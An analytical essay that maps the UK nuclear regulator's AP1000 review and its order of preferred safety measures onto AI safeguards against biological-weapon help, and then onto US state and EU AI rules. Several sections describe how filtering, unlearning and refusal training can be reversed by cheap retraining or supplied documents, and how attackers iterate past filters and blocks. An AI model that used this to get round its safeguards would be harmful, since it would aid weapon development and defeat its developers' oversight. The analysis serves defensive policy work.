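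Explosive systems in other industries often include a safe-arm device, a movable barrier in the explosive chain. While the barrier is in place, the main charge cannot fire even if the igniter does. In 2011, ONR thought it reasonable to expect such a device in the AP1000 valves and asked Westinghouse to justify leaving the device out.

Westinghouse argued that little in the space-industry standard applied directly to its valves. The inspector disagreed and said the barrier device was a relevant safety feature. But ONR also wanted to know how the device would affect overall risk, because a stuck barrier would stop the valve from opening in a real emergency.

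Westinghouse calculated the frequency of core damage with and without the device, using a range of assumptions. The device made core damage more likely in almost every case. It helped only if the barrier failed to move out of the way less than once in 100,000 demands, a level of reliability Westinghouse thought unlikely for a mechanical device. ONR's risk specialists agreed that the device would increase the overall risk, and the inspector accepted its absence.

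The result depended on other equipment reliably preventing false signals, so ONR expects a licensee to reassess the question if that equipment's reliability changes.

### What happens if a valve opens by mistake

If one of the large valves opened at full power, reactor water would escape and the pressure would fall rapidly, which is the kind of accident the cooling system is meant to handle. In 2011, inspectors also worried that the sudden flow might damage the pipes.

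The main computer-based protection system, which shuts down the reactor and starts emergency cooling, could cause an accident by itself. A software fault might send a false signal to the valves and also disable the system's other safety functions. British practice is to assume those functions are unavailable when the protection system has caused the accident.

Westinghouse had claimed that the protection system would send such a signal no more than once in 1,000 years. ONR normally treats a fault as part of the design basis if it could happen more than once in 100,000 years, so the claimed rate would have had to be 100 times lower to exclude this fault. Westinghouse could not easily have claimed a lower rate for the same computer, because ONR accepts no failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for a complex programmable system, although some other regulators accept one in 100,000.

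Westinghouse proposed a separate device to block false signals, but so near the end of Step 4 that inspectors could not assess it properly. This became issue GI-AP1000-CI-04. ONR's second *GDA close-out for the AP1000 reactor* (2017) describes the version of the blocking device that Westinghouse developed for Britain.

The device blocks signals to the valves unless plant conditions suggest a real need. One of its inputs is the level in the tanks that supply water early in an accident. The device contains no software, so a programming error in the main system should not affect it. Each of the protection system's four divisions has its own device, and operators can remove the block by hand.

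A stuck blocker could be as dangerous as a barrier in the explosive chain. Westinghouse reduced this risk by designing the blocker to need electricity to block a signal. If its internal power supply fails, it stops blocking and the protection system can still open the valves. Westinghouse calculated that the whole system, including the blockers, would still fail no more than once in 1,000 demands.

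The target for false signals was less than once in 10 million years, which is 10,000 times stricter than the original claim and 100 times stricter than ONR's normal threshold for leaving a fault out of the design basis. Westinghouse chose this target because it could not assume that the rest of the protection system would work after such a fault. ONR accepted the calculation for a conceptual design and left the licensee to confirm it with the final components.

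The safety case relied partly on a very low estimated frequency of a valve opening, but Westinghouse also examined what would happen if one did. Its expert panel concluded that pipes could bend, cables to a neighbouring valve could tear and some check valves could jam shut, but that operators could still shut the plant down safely. ONR accepted this conclusion too.

### A second way to send the signal

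The AP1000 also has a diverse actuation system, which can shut down the reactor and start emergency cooling if the main protection system fails. Some of its functions are automatic, while operators trigger others manually, including opening the squib valves.

In the original design, the automatic system acted only if both of its two channels detected a fault. One broken channel would disable the system, and operators would have had to take it out of service for maintenance while the reactor was running. The system also shared a type of programmable chip with part of the main system, and the same company was to design both. A fault in that technology might therefore have affected both the main system and its backup. ONR raised these problems as issues GI-AP1000-CI-01 and GI-AP1000-CI-02.

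Westinghouse replaced the chips with conventional electronics and added channels. Some functions now act when two of three channels detect a fault. If each channel fails independently on 1 per cent of demands, the difference is large:

- needing both of two channels: about 2 × 0.01 = 2 per cent chance of failure
- needing any two of three: about 3 × 0.01² = 0.03 per cent

The system can also keep working while someone tests one channel, and a single false reading still cannot trigger it.

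Other functions used two pairs of sensors and needed a signal from each pair. Each pair monitored one of the reactor's two cooling loops, so the system might respond late to a fault that first appeared in only one loop. After ONR questioned this, Westinghouse agreed to let signals from any two of the four sensors trigger these functions, provided that further analysis showed no harmful effects.

The backup needs electricity to send its signals, so a complete loss of power would disable it. Westinghouse argued that a backup designed to send its signals when it lost power might cause unnecessary shutdowns and false starts of the safety equipment. ONR found this reasonable because the backup is a Class 2 system that supports the main protection system, and ONR did not ask for the backup to be Class 1. The squib valves are Class 1. To prevent a fire from triggering them, Westinghouse put the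 equipment that arms the valves in a different cabinet from the equipment that sends the final signal.

According to ONR's *GDA close-out for the AP1000® Pressurised Water Reactor* (2017), the new design met its target of being unavailable less than 1 per cent of the time, except for two manual controls. Those for the final pressure-lowering valves and for draining the large tank were calculated to be unavailable 1.0023 per cent of the time. The excess is trivial compared with the uncertainty in the calculation, but ONR still asked for improvements in the detailed design. It also noted that some automatic functions would miss the target during tests lasting about 16 hours a year.

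### When the passive part lacked evidence

ONR also found a weakness in a part of the cooling system that depends much less on valves. If normal cooling stops but no pipe has broken, hot water from the reactor circulates naturally through a heat exchanger inside the large tank. The tank water eventually boils, and the steam condenses on the containment wall. Most of the condensed water should run back into the tank.

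Westinghouse had assumed how much of this water would be lost on the way, for instance by dripping off the wall, without enough evidence. The assumption matters because the tank loses only the water that fails to return. If a fraction *r* returns, then at a constant rate of boiling

time until the tank runs low ∝ 1 ÷ (1 − r)

If 90 per cent of the water returns, it lasts ten times as long as it would with no return, but this falls to five times if 80 per cent returns. Overestimating the return rate by ten percentage points could therefore halve the cooling time, even if no equipment fails.

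This issue, GI-AP1000-FS-06, affected every AP1000 in the world. Westinghouse ran physical tests, changed its methods of analysis and the plant, and revised its claims about how long passive systems could keep the reactor in a safe, stable state. ONR says its evaluation and the US regulator's were "very influential" in bringing Westinghouse to an adequate position.

Tests at plants under construction revealed two further problems. In China, engineers testing a new reactor's hot systems before startup found a source of debris that could help block the screens protecting the water's return path to the fuel. Trials in a control room simulator showed that some of Westinghouse's estimates of human error were no longer justified. ONR learned of both problems through its contacts with the US regulator.

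### What ONR left for the licensee

ONR issued the Design Acceptance Confirmation on 24 March 2017. By then it had recorded 708 assessment findings, 112 of them since 2014. A finding is something a future licensee must resolve, usually because it depends on the site, the operator's choices or the finished equipment. Nine findings came directly from the reports on the squib valves, the blocker and the diverse actuation system.

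| Subject | What the licensee would have to do |
|---|---|
| Valve maintenance | Choose where and how to service the valves, considering radiation doses and the risk of dropping loads |
| Qualification | Test enough explosive units of the kind the plant would actually use |
| Storage and service conditions | Measure temperature, humidity and radiation throughout each unit's life |
| Electrical testing | Use suitable equipment and lower currents, and check for short circuits |
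| Reliability | Justify the number of units tested at the factory and at each shutdown |
| Ageing | Test igniters separately, from both storage and service |
| Blocking device | Complete its safety case and confirm its reliability and independence |
| Diverse actuation: safety case | Complete the design and show that it meets the relevant standards |
| Diverse actuation: reliability | Meet the target for every function and improve reliability during maintenance |

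ONR also asked for updates to the overall risk estimate to cover more ways in which a squib valve might open by mistake.

No British licensee has had to resolve these findings for an operating AP1000 or supply the missing evidence about the explosive units. NuGen planned to build three of the reactors at Moorside in Cumbria and expected to start operating them from 2024, but its owner, Toshiba, abandoned the project in 2018.

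### Newer passive designs

Three more recent designs have entered the shorter version of the assessment. One of them, GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300, completed Step 2 in December 2025. ONR found no fundamental shortfall that would prevent the reactor's use in Britain. This is more limited than its conclusion on the AP1000, because ONR examines most of the detailed evidence in Step 3. GE Vernova Hitachi had asked for only the first two steps, which do not lead to a Design Acceptance Confirmation.

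ONR has accepted the BWRX-300's general approach to safety, but a future applicant would still have to prove that the reactor's particular systems perform adequately. The AP1000 assessment suggests that inspectors would examine the valves and signals that start the BWRX-300's passive condensers as closely as the natural circulation.

Holtec also chose a two-step assessment for its SMR-300, a small pressurised water reactor that relies on passive cooling in an accident. The assessment moved to Step 2 in August 2024. At that step, too, inspectors look for fundamental problems and leave most of the detailed proof until later.

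Rolls-Royce SMR chose the full assessment for its own pressurised water reactor, which combines passive and active safety systems. The design entered Step 3 in July 2024, and completion was then planned for August 2026. In this step, ONR examines the detailed evidence for a design, including test results and the computer models behind its cooling claims.

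## Where AI safeguards would fall in the order

AI developers could rank their own safeguards by ONR's order of preference. The one harm considered here is a language model (an AI system that learns from text and produces text) giving someone real help towards a biological weapon. "Real help" means that the person is noticeably more likely to succeed than they would be with only a library and a search engine.

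AI developers have at least seven kinds of safeguard against this. ONR has never classified them, so their places in the table are a matter of interpretation.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | Closest place in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Never training on the relevant material | The developer finds the material, and nobody supplies it later | Above the list, as a smaller hazard inventory |
| Removing the capability afterwards | The removal is thorough, and later training does not reverse it | Passive |
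| Building a narrow model | The model's subject excludes the dangerous one, and nobody widens it | Above the list, and inherently safe in extreme cases |
| Training the model to refuse | The model recognises the request, and nobody persuades or retrains it | Automatic active |
| Automatic filters on inputs and outputs | The filter recognises the danger, and all traffic passes through it | Automatic active |
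| Human review of flagged use | Something raises a flag, and a reviewer understands it and acts in time | Manually started active |
| Terms of use | The user chooses to obey them | Administrative |

Where the model runs also matters. A company that keeps a model on its own servers controls every safeguard in the table. If it publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download, users can switch off the filters and train the model further.

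### Leaving the material out of training

The most thorough public test of this approach is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used a keyword list to flag documents containing at least two terms linked to dangerous biology. For one model, they discarded every flagged document, which removed 8 to 9 per cent of the total. For another, they used a second program in the last stage of training to find and keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering in two stages took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

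The researchers used a public multiple-choice exam on related but fairly harmless biology, and did not test whether the models could help with a weapon. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on this exam, against 25 per cent for guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version, in which they had to rate each answer without seeing the others. Their general knowledge showed no loss.

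The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of related text, over ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on unrelated text had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a leading method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics.

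Filtering can be more precise than this. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was a 30th. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, and filtering had more effect on larger models.

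A test on weapons-related material had a weaker result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of models at Anthropic, a large AI developer. This reduced the models' advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 per cent, leaving about two thirds of it, while preserving useful abilities.

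These results all support filtering as a way to reduce a model's knowledge, but none shows how much less help a would-be attacker would get. O'Brien and colleagues' models were also weak for their size, and far weaker than the best models now on sale.

### What training and documents can restore

A model that lacks certain facts can still use them when they appear in text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions when given a passage containing the answer. A search tool could supply such passages automatically. The researchers point out that anyone with a search tool could read the same pages without the model, which limits how much extra help the model provides. But a model might also explain a difficult paper or connect it with another, and the exam did not measure this.

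Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using supplied passages, so the two safeguards complement each other. No defence in the study withstood supplied passages combined with further training.

The retraining test used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing this filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. The text could be much harder to obtain. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the exam and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous material might require rare expertise. The protection therefore comes mainly from the scarcity of the text, which the model's developer does not control.

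### Taking the capability out afterwards

Retraining a large model from the beginning is expensive, so many researchers have tried "unlearning", which adjusts a finished model's parameters until it performs badly on the unwanted subject. Unlearning resembles a passive safeguard in that it needs no signal, separate program or operator, but the knowledge is often still in the model, like liquid in a tank behind a closed valve. For the largest models in Rathi and Radford's study, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after a leading unlearning method.

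A sturdier approach moves the hazardous knowledge into a part of the model that the developer can delete. Some models contain many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) added new experts to three existing models of this kind and trained the models so that hazardous knowledge gathered in the new experts. They then deleted those experts and used a light form of unlearning on the rest of each model. The table gives one model's scores on the full version of the biology exam, where guessing again scores 25 per cent.

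| State of the Qwen3.5 model | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% |
| New experts deleted, then unlearning | 32.4% |
| Ordinary further training with the new experts put back, then deleted again | 42.8% |
| The same training without putting them back | 63.0% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8 per cent, which compares well with 78.3 per cent for the best unlearning method after the same training. It is the right figure for a developer who finishes training before release. But someone who downloads the model has only the cut-down version, for which 63.0 per cent is the better guide. That is almost exactly the score before unlearning, which suggests that ordinary training reversed the unlearning while the effect of the deletion lasted. A second model showed the same pattern, scoring 64.3 per cent before unlearning and 64.6 after further training. The third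 kept more of the benefit, scoring 70.2 per cent before and 55.7 after. None of this training was meant to restore the missing knowledge.

The method also lowered the Qwen model's score on a general knowledge test by about five percentage points. Across the three models, more than half of the loss was in biology and health subjects.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) separated sensitive subjects from the start of training by giving each its own small module. Training on a sensitive subject always updated its module but only sometimes updated the shared part of the model. The developer could then switch modules on for approved laboratories and off for everyone else. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off worked about as well as filtering, and one training run replaced five.

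The modules worked clearly better than filtering when half of the training documents carried no subject label, which is a realistic problem. Roland and colleagues found that the filtered model predicted text on the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through its training, while the model with modules matched one 60 per cent of the way through. The model with modules was still far from ignorant of these subjects, although part of its score reflects ordinary grammar. The researchers used only about half a million tokens per subject to test whether the knowledge would return, and they expect a larger effort to recover some of it.

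If a company deletes a module before publishing the model, the safeguard resembles a passive measure because nobody has to operate it. If the company instead keeps the module on the server behind a switch, the same design would belong much lower in the order, because safety then depends on the software that checks who is asking and on the staff who decide whom to approve.

### When a narrow model is safe

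A chess program that can only output legal moves cannot explain laboratory work, whatever its user types. For this harm, it comes about as close to ONR's inherent safety as software can, provided nobody connects it to something else. A language model that answers questions about train times is less clear-cut, because it usually starts as a general model with much wider knowledge.

Restricting an AI model to a narrow subject makes it safer only if that subject excludes dangerous knowledge. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences instead of ordinary text, and researchers use them to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. They cannot advise a beginner in plain language, but they could help a specialist design something harmful. They are also small and easy to modify, and developers usually publish them openly.

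Maiwald and colleagues trained such models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without proteins from viruses. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins. One family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and some others showed almost none. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model. Scale AI, a company that supplies and tests AI training data, reports similar doubts after its research with Princeton University and others found that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered biological models.

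These findings matter because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason why open release is acceptable, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). ONR says inherent safety must be consistent with the facility's purpose, and the same limit applies to filtering, since a model built to study viruses has to be trained on data about them.

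### Whether ignorance makes the harm impossible

A filtered model could be called inherently safe because no wording of a question can extract a fact that the model neither contains nor can work out, whereas a model that refuses to answer may still contain the fact. The claim would hold only while nobody retrained the model or gave it the missing documents, but ONR's own example, the narrow tank, has conditions too. A company that runs a model on its own servers can prevent outsiders from retraining it and can restrict the documents and tools it uses.

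The case against is stronger for a general-purpose model. An engineer can calculate from a tank's diameter that enough neutrons will escape, but nobody can predict a model's abilities from a list of documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, acquired some basic French from short phrases scattered through English web pages. A filter that removed every French document would have missed those phrases. A capable model might also deduce a missing fact from permitted ones, and this becomes more likely as models reason better.

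The evidence for a filtered model is therefore a record of failed attempts to get the knowledge out of it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that such attempts give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave. A filtered model can also change much faster than a tank. The tank walls at Novosibirsk bulged over many years, while someone with a downloaded model and the right text could retrain it within a day.

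Filtering fits better under another of ONR's ideas, keeping the inventory of harmful material as small as the purpose allows, because a filter reduces that inventory and fails when someone adds to it. A laboratory with very little uranium has to rule out such a build-up, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

"Passive measure" is a less accurate label for filtering. A passive measure, such as a shielding wall, stands between the hazard and people, but a filtered model has no such barrier. If a user supplies a document that was filtered out, the model will use it like any other.

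In principle KP.8 of its 2026 draft, ONR asks companies to identify the types, quantities and forms of radioactive material in every system that contains any. AI developers would find a similar inventory of their training data hard to produce, because a collection can hold hundreds of millions of documents and no one has read them all. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering in public, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Fissile material also has a minimum critical mass, but there is no known equivalent for biological knowledge, an amount below which a model could not give real help.

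### Refusals, filters, reviewers and rules

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups data filtering with training that adjusts a model's behaviour, because both leave their effects in the model's parameters. Refusal training looks as passive as filtering on that basis, but it operates more like an automatic trip, because the model has to recognise each dangerous request and respond to it. An engineer would object that this trip is part of the equipment it is meant to stop, since the same parameters produce both the refusal and the answer. Anyone who can retrain the model can therefore weaken the refusal and leave the knowledge intact. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing safeguards of this general kind.

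Refusal training and filtering can still work together, though there was reason to fear that a model ignorant of a subject would not know when to refuse. Rathi and Radford found that after their most thorough token filtering, models refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same refusal training. Refusal training worked badly when the filtering removed whole medical documents, and those models refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

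Separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs are the closest match to ONR's automatic active measures. They have a sensor, a decision and an action, and they can block a supplied document that a model trained on filtered data would still read. But a pressure sensor measures a physical quantity with a known safe limit, while a text filter has to judge meaning. The same question may come from a vaccine researcher or an attacker, so a filter set to catch every attacker would also block many researchers.

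Human review resembles the overfilling tank's alarm and hand-operated valve. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how tools, staff and outside partners identify suspicious activity. Investigators then examine it, try to establish who is responsible and ban the accounts. Unlike the tank's operator, who knew what the alarm meant, a reviewer has to infer a person's intentions from text, and may do so after the person has received the answer, when a ban can only prevent further help.

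Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven areas of harm. According to McPhillips's CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the report describes five biological cases. Users got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. The cases show that review catches some people whom the earlier safeguards let through, but not how many it misses.

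Terms of use are administrative measures, but they are weaker than those in a nuclear plant, where the people following a procedure are trained employees with good reason to want it to work. A rule against making weapons depends on the cooperation of the person it is meant to stop. In practice, it mostly gives the company grounds to close an account, and even that assumes the account belongs to the person misusing it. In one of Anthropic's cybercrime cases, attackers used another organisation's stolen access key to run an AI model for about three weeks.

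### Failures that somebody causes on purpose

In its 2026 glossary, ONR defines an accident as an "unintended event", such as an operator's error or an equipment failure. Its safety principles leave deliberate attacks mainly to a separate set of security principles. When an AI helps someone towards a biological weapon, that person nearly always wants the safeguard to fail, so this harm is largely outside what the order of preference was written for.

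ONR expects measures with fewer dependencies to be more reliable, which suits failures that happen by chance. An analyst can then estimate how often the plant will need a measure, whereas an attacker chooses how often to try. If a text filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, a safeguard that fails on average once in 1,000 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts, and a 95 per cent chance in 3,000. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from each failure. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that used AI to check whether security products could detect its malicious software, and to rebuild the software until the products no longer detected it. Human review ranks low in the order, but it can limit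 the number of attempts, for example by banning an account after ten suspicious requests.

Backups are also less effective against an attacker. Suppose two filters each miss one request in 1,000. If an attacker can tell which filter blocked a request, and can keep a wording that passes one while working on the other, success might take about 2,000 attempts on average instead of a million. Because every copy of a model is the same, a method that works on one will usually work on all of them, which is a common cause failure, and people can share the method online.

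Having fewer dependencies still helps somewhat, because each one is a possible target for an attacker, but who controls them matters more than how many there are. Refusal training needs no separate equipment, yet it is among the easiest safeguards to undo once an attacker has the model's parameters. An outsider cannot simply remove a filter on a company's server, even though the filter depends on far more equipment.

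The order therefore applies fairly well to an open-weight model. The user can discard the filters, nobody reviews the conversations, and missing knowledge is the only safeguard in the table that is still hard to overcome. For a model on a company's server, an active filter may protect better than missing knowledge, particularly when the user can supply documents.

Being able to revise a safeguard also matters more when people are trying to defeat it. A fixed design for a gravity-driven cooling system can remain adequate for decades if people maintain it, because physical forces do not adapt to the design. People do adapt to AI safeguards and find new ways around them. A company can change a filter the day after someone defeats it, but it cannot change the copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

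## What an AI regulator could adopt from the UK method

Lawmakers in three US states and the European Union now expect the largest AI developers to write down how they will prevent a catastrophe. None of them has said which kinds of safeguard a developer should prefer. A regulator could set an order of preference like ONR's, though other parts of the UK method would be easier to adopt and might do more good.

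### What AI rules require at the end of 2026

The three state laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws mainly address "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts, unless the information is publicly available in much the same form.

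The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework describes how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, its mitigations and its use of outside assessors. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same list but requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject.

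The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly independent audit. No other state had required one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California's SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in response to the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

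The EU's code of practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Act itself is binding. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, access models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

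| Rules | Position in December 2026 | Duty concerning safeguards | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Describe the company's approach | None required, but the company must describe its use of third parties |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Describe in detail how the company handles them | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same as California | Annual audit of compliance |
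| EU code of practice | Voluntary, under a binding Act | Use "appropriate" safeguards and justify the remaining risk | Independent evaluators, unless the developer meets certain conditions |

None of these texts ranks safeguards by kind. The state laws refer to them only as "mitigations". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that an earlier version of SB 53 prescribed no particular standards for developers' plans, and the final version doesn't either.

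*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives eight examples of safety mitigations. The first three are filtering the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and training the model to refuse. This order happens to resemble ONR's, but the code presents the items only as examples. Its test for a safeguard is whether it is robust enough against attack, given how the developer releases the model.

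On cybersecurity, the code comes closer to ONR's approach. It lists specific measures for protecting a model from theft. A developer that departs from one must achieve the same objective another way and justify the alternative to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. ONR similarly lets a company depart from its principles if the result is equally safe.

### An order that developers must justify departing from

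A published order of safeguards would have most effect at the start of a project. A developer can filter training data only before or during training, whereas it can add refusals and output filters to a finished model. A company that starts with the late, cheap safeguards may never seriously consider filtering. If it had to consider filtering first, it would have to explain why filtering was not reasonably practicable before moving on to other safeguards. Loss of useful biological knowledge would be a better justification than cost, since filtering needs little computing compared with training.

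Regulators might not need new legislation to ask for such explanations. Signatories to the EU code already have to describe every safety mitigation and its limitations, and record why they chose the practices they rely on. The AI Office could ask which other safeguards they considered and why they rejected them. In New York, the office that will administer the RAISE Act may consider extra reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, and these requirements could plausibly cover the same question.

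The main difficulty is that the right order of safety measures depends on whether people can download the model, so a single list would mislead some developers. Separate lists for downloadable and hosted models would solve most of this problem.

An order of preference could also become a requirement, like the ratchet that Fingleton described in nuclear design. An AI regulator could repeat this mistake by expecting every developer to copy the strictest filter on the market, even if it removed material that medical researchers need. Samwald and colleagues recognise this danger and encourage methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing biomedical abilities.

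There is little evidence to base a ranking of AI safeguards on, but ONR cited none for its ranking of nuclear safety measures either. A ranking with so little support is acceptable as a default that a company can depart from by giving good reasons, but not as a binding rule.

### A high rank is not proof

ONR ranks a passive measure above an active one but still expects evidence that the passive measure works. Keeping the ranking separate from the evidence would be valuable for AI because developers can easily present a method as a result. For example, filtering the training data is an attempt at *designed inability*, the lack of a dangerous capability because of how the developer built the model. Only tests on the finished model can show whether the attempt succeeded.

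The EU code already contains something like ONR's calculation for an "unprotected plant". Developers must compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from a "fully elicited" model, one that testers have pushed to the limit of its capabilities. They must also give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as one without refusal training.

A data filter remains in that version, because nobody can take it out without further training. A shielding wall remains in ONR's calculation for a similar reason, and ONR's three conditions for crediting shielding work surprisingly well here:

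- The developer has to guarantee that the safeguard is present, so it needs records of what it removed and tests of what the model still knows.
- The event under consideration must not damage the safeguard. If an attacker can download the model and retrain it, the developer should test it after retraining.
- The safeguard must protect people simply by being there. A data filter fails this condition if users can supply the missing documents.

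A regulator applying these conditions would give a filter some credit in a hosted model with restricted tools and much less in a downloadable model.

The best argument against demanding this evidence from everyone is that a realistic retraining test needs dangerous text, which is expensive to assemble and which most companies should not possess. Government laboratories might have to run the most sensitive tests, or developers could use harmless substitutes and accept more uncertainty. The EU code mentions substitutes for tests that would involve classified material.

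### More evidence for the safeguards that matter most

A nuclear company holds the main equipment for each vital safety function to the highest standards. An AI developer could do the same with its main safeguard against each catastrophic harm. If it relied mainly on an output filter to keep weapons advice from users, the filter would need thorough testing, independent review and constant monitoring. The developer would need very little evidence that its terms of use work, because nobody would be depending on them.

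This would improve on how AI rules grade their demands now. The state laws use computing power and revenue, which are easy to measure but are poor guides to hazard. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models took

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

or about one 4,400th of the legal threshold. A specialised model of viral proteins would fall outside the state laws even if it were far larger, because they cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use.

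Under the EU code, scrutiny should be proportionate to risk, but small and medium-sized companies can give less detail in their reports to suit their size and capacity. ONR does not accept a company's limited means as a reason for a lower standard. A small company can publish a dangerous model, so ONR's approach makes more sense for the worst harms.

The nuclear grading depends on knowing what would happen without a given safety function. Engineers can calculate how fast fuel heats up when cooling stops, but experts disagree about how much an AI model's advice would help someone make a weapon, so developers and regulators would often disagree about the grade. Attackers also look for the least protected route to the harm, which may be through a safeguard that the developer classed as minor.

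### Limits on what a developer may claim

ONR limits the reliability a company can claim for complex or identical systems, regardless of its calculations. AI developers could use a similar limit. If testers make 3,000 attempts to obtain dangerous help from a model and all fail, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the public then makes 100,000 such attempts a year, the evidence is consistent with about 100 successes, or more if the public is more skilful than the testers.

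A developer might add a second filter with the same test result and multiply the two failure rates to claim that only one attack in a million would succeed. But if the developer trained both filters on the same examples, the same disguised request could get past both. If the regulator accepted no claim better than 1 in 1,000 for filters of similar design, the second filter would not count towards the claim until the developer showed that it worked differently.

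ONR could draw on equipment failure data when it chose its figures, but no comparable record exists for AI. Any number an AI regulator chose would be largely a guess, and AI companies might come to treat it as a target, as nuclear companies did with ONR's basic safety objectives.

A limit based on testing effort might suit AI better. If skilled testers spent 500 hours attacking a model without success, the developer could claim only that the model withstood 500 hours of attack by people of that skill. The limit would come from the evidence, so the regulator would not need to choose a number.

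The EU code requires developers to include a "safety margin" for abilities that tests failed to reveal, improvements after the assessment, and users who circumvent the safeguards. Developers must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. These are the right uncertainties, but the code leaves the developer to decide how large the margin should be.

### Who makes the argument

All these AI rules leave the developer responsible for its own safety documents, as the UK does with nuclear companies. The EU code makes executives who run activities such as research or products responsible for the risks those activities create, and requires another executive who doesn't run them to monitor how the company manages the risks.

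A state framework is still much weaker than a nuclear safety case. It describes a company's general approach, while a safety case argues that a particular installation is safe. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework and up to $3 million for later ones. These fines give companies a reason to promise little, since a vague framework is hard to breach. A nuclear inspector would reject a vague safety case as inadequate.

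The report that the EU code requires for each model is effectively a safety case. It must contain a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

Researchers have also proposed using the name "safety case" for AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) points to nuclear power and aviation, where safety cases are already common. One of its co-authors, Markus Anderljung, later helped lead the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from doing so, that it is trustworthy despite being able to cause harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

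The UK AI Security Institute has worked on the first two. In 2024, its researchers and others published a template for arguing that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. The developer works out how an attacker might use the model, designs tasks that represent those uses, and shows that the model fails them. The template uses the claims, arguments and evidence notation from Adelard, a consultancy with long experience of nuclear safety cases.

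These proposals draw on nuclear practice mainly for the format of the argument, and do not adopt ONR's preference for some kinds of safeguard over others. The hacking template relies on tests showing that the model cannot yet do something, rather than on an inability designed into it, so the argument holds only until a more capable model passes the tests.

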